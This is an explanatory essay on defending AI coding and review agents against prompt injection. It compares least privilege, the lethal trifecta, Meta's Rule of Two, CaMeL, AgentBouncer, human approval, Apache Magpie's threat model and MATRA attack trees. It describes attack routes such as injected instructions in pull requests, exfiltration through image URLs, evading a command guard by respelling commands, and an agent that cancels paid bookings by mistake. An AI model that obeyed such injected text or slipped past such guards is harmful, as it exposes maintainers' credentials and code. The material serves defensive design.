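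Stopping the agent from merging code limits the consequences of a flawed review by the agent but doesn't correct the review. A maintainer who sees no warning about a security module may check it less carefully and merge it. The protection therefore depends on the maintainer reviewing the code as if the agent had said nothing, which reduces the time the agent saves.

Blocking the stranger's configuration file would stop three of these four attacks. The fourth used the pull request description, which the agent has to read to do its job.

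### Least privilege and secrets out of reach

The principle of least privilege is to give each part of a system only the permissions its task requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there, which is a reason to apply the principle to agents.

For the reviewer, least privilege means a token that can only post comments, tools that can only read the pull request and comment on it, and no other secrets in the job. With these limits, a stranger who controls everything the model writes still can't use it to change the code. This holds whether or not the stranger has read the configuration, as long as GitHub enforces the token's permissions. In the previous section's terms, least privilege reduces the attacker's effective authority.

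Restricting tools can also block legitimate work. In *GitInject*, it prevented one of the five ordinary tasks because that task needed a command line. Maintainers also have to work out which permissions each task needs and revise them when the task changes.

Many projects may not have done this. Madatha found that fewer than 1% of agent configuration files declared limits on permissions, compared with 33% of workflow files. The result is only indicative, because the program that searched for these declarations was unreliable and found just 31 real ones. Some harnesses also set permissions elsewhere, so an agent whose file declares no limits may still have some.

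Madatha proposes managing configuration files like other software, with a digital fingerprint for each approved version. Checking files against these fingerprints could reject a stranger's CLAUDE.md, as long as the list of approved fingerprints doesn't also come from the stranger's branch. Tests with deliberate violations showed that the checks work as intended, but Madatha has not yet measured their effect on developers' work.

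Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach is a special case of least privilege. An agent can't reveal a key it has no way to obtain, even if an instruction not to reveal the key fails. But every copy has to be out of reach, as the theft of Google's key from another program's memory showed.

It would be safer to run the reviewer's model without the repository token and save its review as plain text. A separate program on another machine would hold the token and post the text. The agent also needs a key to call its model, so another program outside its machine would have to add that key to each request. This setup takes more work to build and maintain. It protects the credentials, but the posting program can't check whether the review is honest.

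### The lethal trifecta

A designer can also consider an agent's abilities in combination. Willison warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally all at once. An attacker can put an instruction in the content that makes such an agent read the private data and send it to the attacker.

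The attack needs all three abilities, so removing any one of them prevents it. An agent that never sees an attacker's text receives no malicious instruction. One without private data has nothing to leak, and one that can't communicate has no way to send the data out. This protection works even if the model fails to recognise an attack and the attacker knows the design. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

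Removing an ability completely is hard. Willison points out that an agent can send data by loading an image or offering the user a link, as well as by posting a message. Users who combine tools from different sources may also give an agent all three abilities without noticing.

The rule covers only the theft of data. If the reviewer has no secrets and can read only public code, but can merge pull requests, a stranger could still use it to put a backdoor into the project.

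### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to agents that can do damage. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

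An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's email and sends replies. The designer can let it read messages only from trusted senders, give it no sensitive data, or require approval for replies to anyone outside a trusted list. For an internal coding agent that must change production systems, Meta suggests filtering everything it reads by author, much like the trusted-author check in *GitInject*.

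An agent may change configuration during a session if the change breaks the attacker's path. For example, it could browse the web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. A malicious instruction from the web might still be in its input, but the agent could no longer send the files out.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes access to any sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to the user's security. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk" in the diagram.

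Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule more consistent but harder to apply. The reviewer reads strangers' text and posts comments, so it has A and C. If maintainers merge whatever it approves, it should also count as having B, because its comments then affect something that matters, even if its token can only comment and its job holds no secrets. The rule gives little protection until the designer has decided which systems are sensitive, and that takes the same analysis as working out effective authority.

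The rule reduces the agent's autonomy, since either the agent loses a function or a person has to supervise it. Meta says the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. A misleading code review can have serious consequences if somebody relies on it, even though it might look like a case of false information.

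### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, lets an agent read untrusted text without letting that text choose the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

A privileged language model receives only the user's trusted request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted content but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.

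Suppose the user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in some messages and email him about a meeting. The privileged model writes a plan with three steps: read the messages, extract the address and send the email. An attacker who has written "send the files to me instead" in one of the messages can't add that step to the plan, because the privileged model never sees what the messages say.

The attacker can still try to make the quarantined model return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy uses these labels to allow or refuse the call. A policy might refuse to send anything to an address that came from an untrusted message. This also blocks the user's legitimate request, unless the policy makes an exception or asks the user to confirm.

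The capabilities Hardy proposed for the confused deputy problem served a similar purpose. The interpreter keeps the user's authority separate from the attacker's text, and no wording can make it drop a label.

The guarantee holds only if the user's request, the system prompt and some of the tools are trustworthy, and somebody has written correct policies. An attacker who has read a policy can look for an action that it wrongly allows, but can't override it by giving the interpreter instructions. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. AgentDojo consists largely of office work, so the result may not carry over to programming.

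*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) argues that CaMeL suits coding agents badly because it fixes the plan in advance. When a test fails, a coding agent uses the error message to decide what to do next, as a programmer would. If an attacker could have influenced that message, CaMeL can't let it change the plan without giving up the separation between the plan and untrusted data. The paper's experiments didn't include CaMeL, so they don't measure how much the fixed plan would hinder a coding agent.

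Reviewing pull requests should suit CaMeL better, because every review follows nearly the same steps. The plan could be to read the changes, have the quarantined model write a review, and post it. A stranger couldn't make that agent look for a token. But the quarantined model would still read the stranger's text, so a misleading description could make it miss a flaw.

CaMeL's policies also look at only one tool call at a time, and only when the call is about to happen. CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before anything runs. It translates the plan into a finite set of states and uses a model checker, a program that searches every path through those states, to test rules such as

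$$\text{Always}\bigl(\text{isolated}(host) \Rightarrow \text{approved}(host)\bigr)$$

Under this rule, an agent that responds to security alerts may disconnect a computer only after the incident team has approved it. If a path through the plan lacks that approval, the checker returns the path so that the privileged model can repair the plan. This avoids a long investigation that would have failed at the last step. The method may reject some safe plans because it treats a loop as if it could stop or continue at any point.

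The restricted Python also limits what such checks can prove. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the restricted version keeps Python features that make programs hard to analyse in advance, including variables whose type can change and errors that alter the order of execution.

### AgentBouncer: checking what programs actually do

A coding agent often runs programs whose effects don't appear in the command it issues. A test in a stranger's pull request might delete a file or open a connection to the attacker's server, but the agent's log would show only that it ran the tests.

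AgentBouncer therefore checks system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. It holds each request until it has made a decision. A list of 60 permitted patterns covers routine requests, and AgentBouncer reuses earlier decisions from the same task. For anything else, a language model judges whether the request is safe and whether the task needs it. The less necessary a request appears, the more certain the model must be that it is safe.

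Joos and Pradel tested an agent that fixes real software issues and can run any command. They combined 85 malicious goals with four delivery methods, for a total of 340 attacks. The methods were a prompt injection, a malicious tool, a harmful script already on the machine, and a repository whose tests contained the attack.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Issues resolved without an attack |
|---|---|---|
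| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules for tool calls | 28.82% | 63.53% |
| Drift: a plan that the agent can revise | 83.53% | 67.06% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool: a model that classifies each tool call | 11.47% | 1.18% |
| AgentSentinel: a monitor that reacts after each event | 33.82% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed list alone | 0% | 8.24% |

In one attack, a tool described as a patch checker also tried to delete a system file containing passwords. AgentSentinel detected the deletion and stopped the program, but the file was already gone. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent went on to fix the issue.

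The fixed list, which uses no model, stopped every attack, and reading it would not have helped an attacker in this test. But it also refused the agent's attempts to save changes to the code, so the only issues resolved were the few where agents submitted a fix without editing the repository. A list tailored to one kind of task could do much better, and Joos and Pradel expect fixed rules to suffice for tasks that follow a known pattern. The reviewer's task is probably regular enough for that.

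AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each task. The model made an average of 7.8 decisions per task, out of about 28,000 requests. Without the list and the stored decisions, the model's calls would have taken an estimated 25.5 hours and cost about $13 per task.

AgentBouncer is more flexible than the fixed list but lacks its firm guarantee. Madatha argues that an unpredictable component can't be a trustworthy control on another, and the 10.59% of attacks that still succeeded partly support his argument. An attacker can try to influence the model that makes the decisions, because it receives the user's task, the tool call and the agent's explanation. Attacks that included text in the task succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for the others.

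Most of the 36 successful attacks did limited harm by themselves, such as reading a potentially sensitive file without sending it anywhere. No attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 categories. But the 340 attacks were a fixed set built from an existing collection, so the 10.59% success rate is not an estimate for an attacker who has read the decision-making model's instructions and revises the attack after each failure. Adaptive attacks raised success rates sharply against most other defences that rely on a model.

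### Human approval

The Rule of Two relies on a person when an agent needs all three properties. A project can also have a person decide whether its agent runs at all. For example, GitHub can require a maintainer's approval before a stranger's pull request starts a workflow. If the maintainer refuses, the agent never starts, and none of the attacks in *GitInject* can work.

Approval doesn't limit the agent's permissions or remove anything from the pull request, so it has no further effect once the maintainer has given it. *GitInject* therefore treats approval as a different way of operating and gives it no score in the table of countermeasures. Approval also makes the agent less useful, because somebody has to inspect each contribution before the agent can help inspect it.

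The approver can make mistakes. Meta gives the example of a user who confirms a warning without reading it. Habit makes this more likely when nearly every request is harmless, and most maintainers will probably approve many runs without ever seeing an attack. Attackers also try to deceive the approver, for example by hiding instructions in comments that GitHub doesn't display.

Neither Meta nor *GitInject* measured how often approvers are wrong, but even a low error rate would matter against a persistent attacker. If a maintainer wrongly approved 5% of disguised attacks, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 64% chance of getting at least one approved.

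Human approval is likely to work better just before an action that would be hard to undo than at the start of a run. A maintainer who approves a run has to predict how a model will react to a stranger's text, which is harder than looking at a particular message and the address it will be sent to. CaMeLoT can check that a plan includes an approval step, but not that the approver will decide correctly.

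A misleading review is difficult to catch even when a maintainer has to approve the agent's comment, because the review looks reasonable and the maintainer would have to read the code to notice the missing warning. Approval before merging can still stop the flawed code, but only if the maintainer examines the change itself rather than confirming the agent's verdict.

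## How should these assumptions be written into a threat model?

If a threat model for the pull-request reviewer said only that the attacker knows the architecture and has limited credentials, it wouldn't help the maintainers choose permissions for the agent's token or decide whether a reported flaw counts. That description is true even of a stranger on GitHub.

Apache Magpie's threat model (2026) is far more detailed. Magpie is an open-source framework of skills, which are instruction files that a harness loads to guide an agent through jobs such as sorting security reports or reviewing pull requests. Maintainers run it on their own workstations, and Apache Magpie's *Still manually triaging security reports?* names the Apache Airflow project as a user. The threat model, revised on 5 November 2026, contains 36 claims about what Magpie protects and 17 disclaimers about what it doesn't.

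### A semi-trusted executor

Magpie's maintainers assign a level of trust to everyone and everything that can affect the agent. They trust the operator, who runs the harness, and configuration that reached the project through a reviewed pull request. They don't trust anyone who writes outside text that the agent reads, even on a project's private tracker, where the security team discusses reports. They call the language model a "semi-trusted executor" because it follows instructions but can make mistakes, and outside text can steer it.

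The threat model has eight adversaries, including these four:

| Adversary | Can | Can't |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious reporter | Send any email to the project's security list | Read the private tracker or see the agent's internal state |
| Hostile public contributor | Read everything public and comment on pull requests | Read the private tracker |
| Hostile repository | Contain any file, even at a path that Magpie uses for configuration | Change the operator's personal settings or installed plugins |
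| Steered agent | Issue any command and write any file that the sandbox allows | Act outside the sandbox except through the guards and the operator's approvals |

The hostile contributor can search the agent's public fixes for hints about an unannounced vulnerability, without having to steer the agent. The word "security" in a pull request's title might be enough.

The steered agent is the operator's own agent after it has read a malicious report and started to follow the report's instructions. It is an unusual entry because it isn't a person. By listing it, the maintainers make the same worst-case assumption as in the search for effective authority, that an injection has already worked. The injection's wording and the attacker's knowledge of how the model reacts then no longer matter.

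Testing also becomes easier. A tester can find out whether a steered agent could read a credential by typing the commands inside the sandbox, without a working injection. The result doesn't depend on which language model the operator uses, whereas five failed injections against one model leave a lot of doubt, as the confidence intervals for *GitInject* showed.

An attacker's text can persist after the run that first read it. One skill copies a report into the private tracker, and a week later another skill reads the tracker to update the case. Any injection in the report then reaches the second skill through the tracker, even though only the security team can open it. Magpie's maintainers therefore treat tracker text as untrusted. Their main remedy is a filter that runs whenever a skill reads such text, though they admit they haven't connected it to every skill. The filter replaces personal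 details with identifiers, so it's unclear how well it would protect against injected instructions.

### What the malicious reporter can read

Under the threat model, the malicious reporter "cannot see the agent's internal state". But Magpie's skills are public, so the reporter is not the black-box attacker this wording could suggest. Apache Magpie's *Writing safe skills* includes the standard paragraph that tells the model to treat a report as data and flag any commands in it. A reporter can read that paragraph and word an attack so that it doesn't look like a command.

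A reader of a third-party copy of an older version of *security-issue-import*, the skill that turns emails into tracker entries, can learn the order of its steps, its categories for incoming messages and how it searches for duplicates. The reader can also learn that the skill proposes to import a report unless the operator objects, and that it drafts replies but never sends them. The copy has placeholders for the names of the mailing list and the tracker, which each project fills in.

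| Subject | What the reporter can read | What stays hidden in a given run |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The published skills | The operator's personal changes, and the project's own if its configuration is private |
| Handling of reports | The steps, categories and duplicate searches | The other reports in the tracker |
| Defences | The guard's code, the default sandbox settings and the list of disclaimers | Whether this operator has installed the guard and the sandbox |
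| Model | The supported harnesses | The harness and model in use |
| Outcome | Any reply that the operator sends | The model's reasoning, its warnings to the operator and any discarded drafts |

A reporter can use the published part without injecting anything. In the copied version, the skill searches each report for GitHub security advisory identifiers. If an existing tracker entry contains the same identifier, the skill proposes merging the two instead of opening a new entry. A reporter who has read this can put an old advisory's identifier in an unrelated report and expect the agent to propose a merge. The operator would see the proposal and could reject it, but only if they noticed that the match was false.

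The reporter can also install Magpie, connect it to their own mailbox and send themselves reports. They would then see everything this copy of the agent does, including its reasoning about each attempt. So the statement that the reporter can't see the agent's internal state is correct only for the live run. It would be more precise to write that the reporter has read every published skill and practised on a copy, but can't see the tracker, the operator's settings or the model's output in the live run.

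Only some of the hidden information needs to stay secret. The tracker contains details of unfixed flaws, so its contents are an asset to protect. The model's reasoning would help a reporter refine an attack, but none of Magpie's claims includes the condition that the reporter doesn't know it.

### What Magpie claims and disclaims

For each claim, the maintainers list the conditions under which it holds, what a violation would look like and how serious it would be. One claim covers agent-guard, a program the harness runs before every shell command. The guard can refuse a command, such as one that would publish a pull request whose title mentions a vulnerability that hasn't been officially announced. The claim is that an injected instruction cannot get the guard to allow a command it would otherwise refuse. Apache Magpie's *agent-guard* explains that the guard checks only the command, not why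 the agent issued it, so it treats an injection and an honest mistake the same way.

A maintainer can lift most of the individual rules by typing a short setting in front of the command, and the names of these settings are public. Injected text can't change the guard's decisions directly, but it might cause the model to type the setting. The threat model includes this risk, and its only claim is that the setting will be visible in the record. The switch that turns off every rule is better protected, because the guard reads it from the environment in which the harness started and ignores it in a command.

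The guard also has to recognise a command however the agent spells it. Several of Magpie's past bugs were spellings that the guard missed. An attacker who has read the code can look for others, although each will work only until the maintainers fix that bug.

One disclaimer says that Magpie doesn't guarantee that the language model will follow its skill, so the operator shouldn't count a skill's instruction to "never close an issue without asking" as a control.

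Another disclaimer says that Magpie offers no defence against a targeted attacker who uses prompt injection and knows that the project folder contains a secret. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains that the sandbox restricts the commands the agent runs, but not the agent's own file-reading tool. Harness settings keep that tool out of the folders where people usually store credentials, but they can't keep it out of the project folder, because the agent needs those files to do its job. Magpie therefore claims that, with the secure setup, the agent can't read credential files, but it makes no such claim about a password left in the project.

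The phrase about what the attacker knows makes this risk sound rarer than it is, because the agent will also read the file for someone who only guessed that it exists. Public set-up instructions often tell developers to save passwords in a file called `.env`, which stays out of the public repository but sits in the project folder. The disclaimer would be clearer if it left out the attacker's knowledge and said that Magpie doesn't protect secrets in any file the agent is allowed to read.

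The attacker still has to get the secret out. The sandbox limits which sites a command can contact, but it allows GitHub, and the standard GitHub command-line program runs outside the sandbox. For that program, Magpie relies mainly on the operator, who has to approve each change before it happens. The threat model assumes that the operator is competent and reads what they approve.

Many of the claims also depend on the secure setup, which *RFC-AI-0002* (Potiuk, 2026) describes as opt-in. An operator who skips it can't rely on those claims.

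### Deciding whether a report counts

When somebody reports a flaw, the threat model tells maintainers to identify the affected component, the inputs that the attacker controls and the attacker that the report assumes. They then go through these questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

1. Is it on the list of known non-findings?
2. Does it affect an unsupported component?
3. Does it need an unsupported configuration?
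4. Does it come from a dependency that Magpie used correctly?
5. Does the attacker need control of a trusted input?
6. Does the attacker need an excluded ability, such as control of the operator's computer?
7. Does a disclaimer cover it?
8. Does it violate a claim?

The maintainers close the report if the answer to any of the first seven questions is "yes", and treat it as valid if the answer to the last is "yes". If every answer is "no", the threat model has a gap, and they have to escalate the report and revise the document. They can close a report only on the basis of something they have documented or confirmed, not a rule that someone has inferred from the code.

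Suppose a reporter finds that Magpie's GitLab tool follows a redirect to another site and sends the user's token there. The tool is supported, an attacker on the network is in scope and no disclaimer applies. Magpie claims that this tool doesn't forward credentials to other sites, so the report is valid and has the highest severity.

Because disclaimers come before claims, a disclaimer that is too broad can cause a real flaw to be dismissed. To check for this, the maintainers routed about 40 past issues, pull requests and code-scanner alerts blind through the draft. Three statements in the draft would have led to the closing of reports about flaws that the project had fixed.

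| Statement in the draft | Flaw it would have dismissed |
|---|---|
| Tools for developing Magpie itself are unsupported | A test program followed links to files outside the sandbox |
| The harness's deny rules are only advisory | Rules meant to stop the agent from writing certain files had no effect |
| Separate limits for each caller of an approved-operations program aren't a security boundary | The agent could edit the policy file that controls the program |

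The maintainers narrowed all three. The second disclaimer, for example, now applies only to rules about shell commands, which an agent can often get around by spelling a command differently. They narrowed two more statements after a later review. In the replay, they also found flaws that had already been fixed but that no claim covered, so they added five claims in November.

Nearly all the past items were real flaws, so the replay mostly tested whether the draft would wrongly rule one out. It was a weaker test of whether the draft would let through reports that should be rejected, and it didn't cover kinds of attack that nobody has reported to the project.

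It also missed a possible conflict between two statements. Magpie claims that a project's own configuration cannot weaken the basic safety rules. But Magpie relies on the language model to apply this rule, and it disclaims any guarantee that the model will follow instructions. Suppose a project's configuration tells the agent to skip a safety rule, and the agent complies. Read literally, the procedure would close a report of this at question 5, because the configuration is a trusted input, or at question 7, so the claim would hardly ever apply. None of the past items involved that claim.

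Attackers have a reason to target the threat model itself, because a false exception in it would cause every later report of the same kind to be dismissed. Magpie has a skill that proposes updates to the threat model from closed reports, so a reporter could plant a comment saying that the team considers some flaw intentional. To guard against this, the maintainers test every proposed change against the flaws they have already fixed and reject any change that would have dismissed one.

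### Estimating risk with attack trees

The severity ratings on Magpie's claims don't show how much a particular control would reduce the risk in one person's installation. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for estimating that. Its example is a hypothetical developer who runs an online booking service alone and lets OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, read customers' emails, run commands and query the live database. The developer talks to the agent through the messaging app Telegram.

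A malicious customer wants other customers' records and sends an email with hidden instructions. Van hamme and colleagues draw this as an attack tree. The harm is at the top, the objectives the attacker must achieve (here, steering the model and getting the data out) are below it, and the ways of achieving each objective are below that.

The analyst rates each way as low, moderate or high likelihood. The attacker can choose the easiest way to achieve an objective but has to achieve all the objectives. If $\ell(v)$ is the likelihood of way $v$, the likelihood of the harm is

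$$L=\min_{o}\;\max_{v\in o}\;\ell(v)$$

where $o$ ranges over the objectives. The analyst then combines $L$ with the impact to get a risk score. For a high-impact harm, a low likelihood scores 3, a moderate one 6 and a high one 9.

| Harm | Controls | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Customer steals records | None | 9 |
| | Sandbox without network access | 9 |
| | Sandbox, approved email recipients only, and filtering of links in the agent's messages | 3 |
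| Competitor overloads the database | None | 9 |
| | Limits on queries and connections | 3 |
| Agent corrupts bookings by mistake | None | 6 |
| | Read-only access to the database | 3 |

The sandbox alone doesn't lower the first score, because the agent's email tool runs outside it. The agent can also send the records out by putting them in the web address of an image, which Telegram loads automatically. The score falls only when the developer also blocks both routes. The likelihood of an attacker steering the model stays high either way, because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

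The last harm involves no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent leaves out the word "unpaid" and cancels paid ones too. Read-only access would prevent this, but the agent then couldn't cancel any bookings. Van hamme and colleagues also suggest having a person confirm each change before the database saves it, which would still let the agent cancel the unpaid ones.

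MATRA doesn't rate the attacker's knowledge separately. The analyst compares the attacker's technical capability with the skill the attack requires, then considers how well the controls work. Publishing a design could therefore affect the score only by lowering the skill required. For example, an attacker with little capability might attempt an attack that needs moderate skill before publication but is easy afterwards. Without effective controls, MATRA's tables give a high likelihood in both cases. With strong controls, publication raises the likelihood from low to moderate and the risk of a serious harm from 3 to 6.

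That increase is reasonable if reading the design helps the attacker get past the controls. It would be misleading for a list of approved email recipients, which works just as well against someone who has read it. An analyst should therefore lower the skill rating only for attacks that the published information makes easier.

All these scores are expert judgements, and Van hamme and colleagues didn't attack a real installation to check them. The formula can also understate risk, because it counts only the easiest way to achieve each objective. If an attacker has five independent ways that each work 30% of the time, trying all five gives an 83% chance that at least one works. The paper therefore recommends looking at the whole tree as well as the score.

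### Rewriting the sentence for the reviewer

Suppose the reviewer's maintainers adopt the safer arrangement described earlier, in which programs outside the agent's machine hold both credentials and post the review. They could then replace "the attacker knows the architecture and has limited credentials" with the following.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone with an ordinary GitHub account and no role in the project, making any number of attempts |
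| Known | Every file in the repository, including the harness, workflow, instructions and tool list, and all public logs and reviews. The attacker has practised on a copy. |
| Not known | The values of the repository token and the model key |
| Can write | The title, description, comments, branch name and every file in their own pull request |
| Read by | The model, which reads the pull request. The posting program and the maintainers, who read the review. The harness loads configuration only from the main branch. |
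| Those readers may | The agent may read the pull request and produce text. The posting program may add that text as a comment, and its token allows nothing else. The maintainers may merge the change. |
| Claimed | Even an attacker who controls every word the model writes can't obtain either credential, or change the project's code without a maintainer's approval. |
| Not claimed | That the model follows its instructions, that a review is accurate, or that a flood of pull requests won't use up the budget |
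| Excluded | Stolen accounts with a role in the project, malicious maintainers, and a compromise of GitHub, the model's provider or the harness's developers |
| Revise when | Somebody adds a tool, secret or permission, another program starts acting on the reviews, the harness loads configuration from a new place, or a report fits no claim, disclaimer or exclusion |

The phrase "limited credentials" described only the attacker's account. The new version also lists what the agent, the posting program and the maintainers may do.

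The threat model doesn't need revising for a new language model, because its claims already assume that the attacker controls what the language model writes. If the maintainers claimed that the reviews were accurate, they would have to retest that claim with every new language model.

The maintainers can now sort reports. If a stranger's hidden text makes the reviewer praise a flawed change, the report describes something they don't claim to prevent, though they may still want to improve the reviewer. If the hidden text makes the repository token appear in a comment, the report is valid, even if the wording was unlikely to work. If someone reports that the harness began loading a new type of rules file from strangers' pull requests after an update, the statement about configuration is no longer true, and the maintainers have to revise the threat model even if nobody has used the file in an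 attack.
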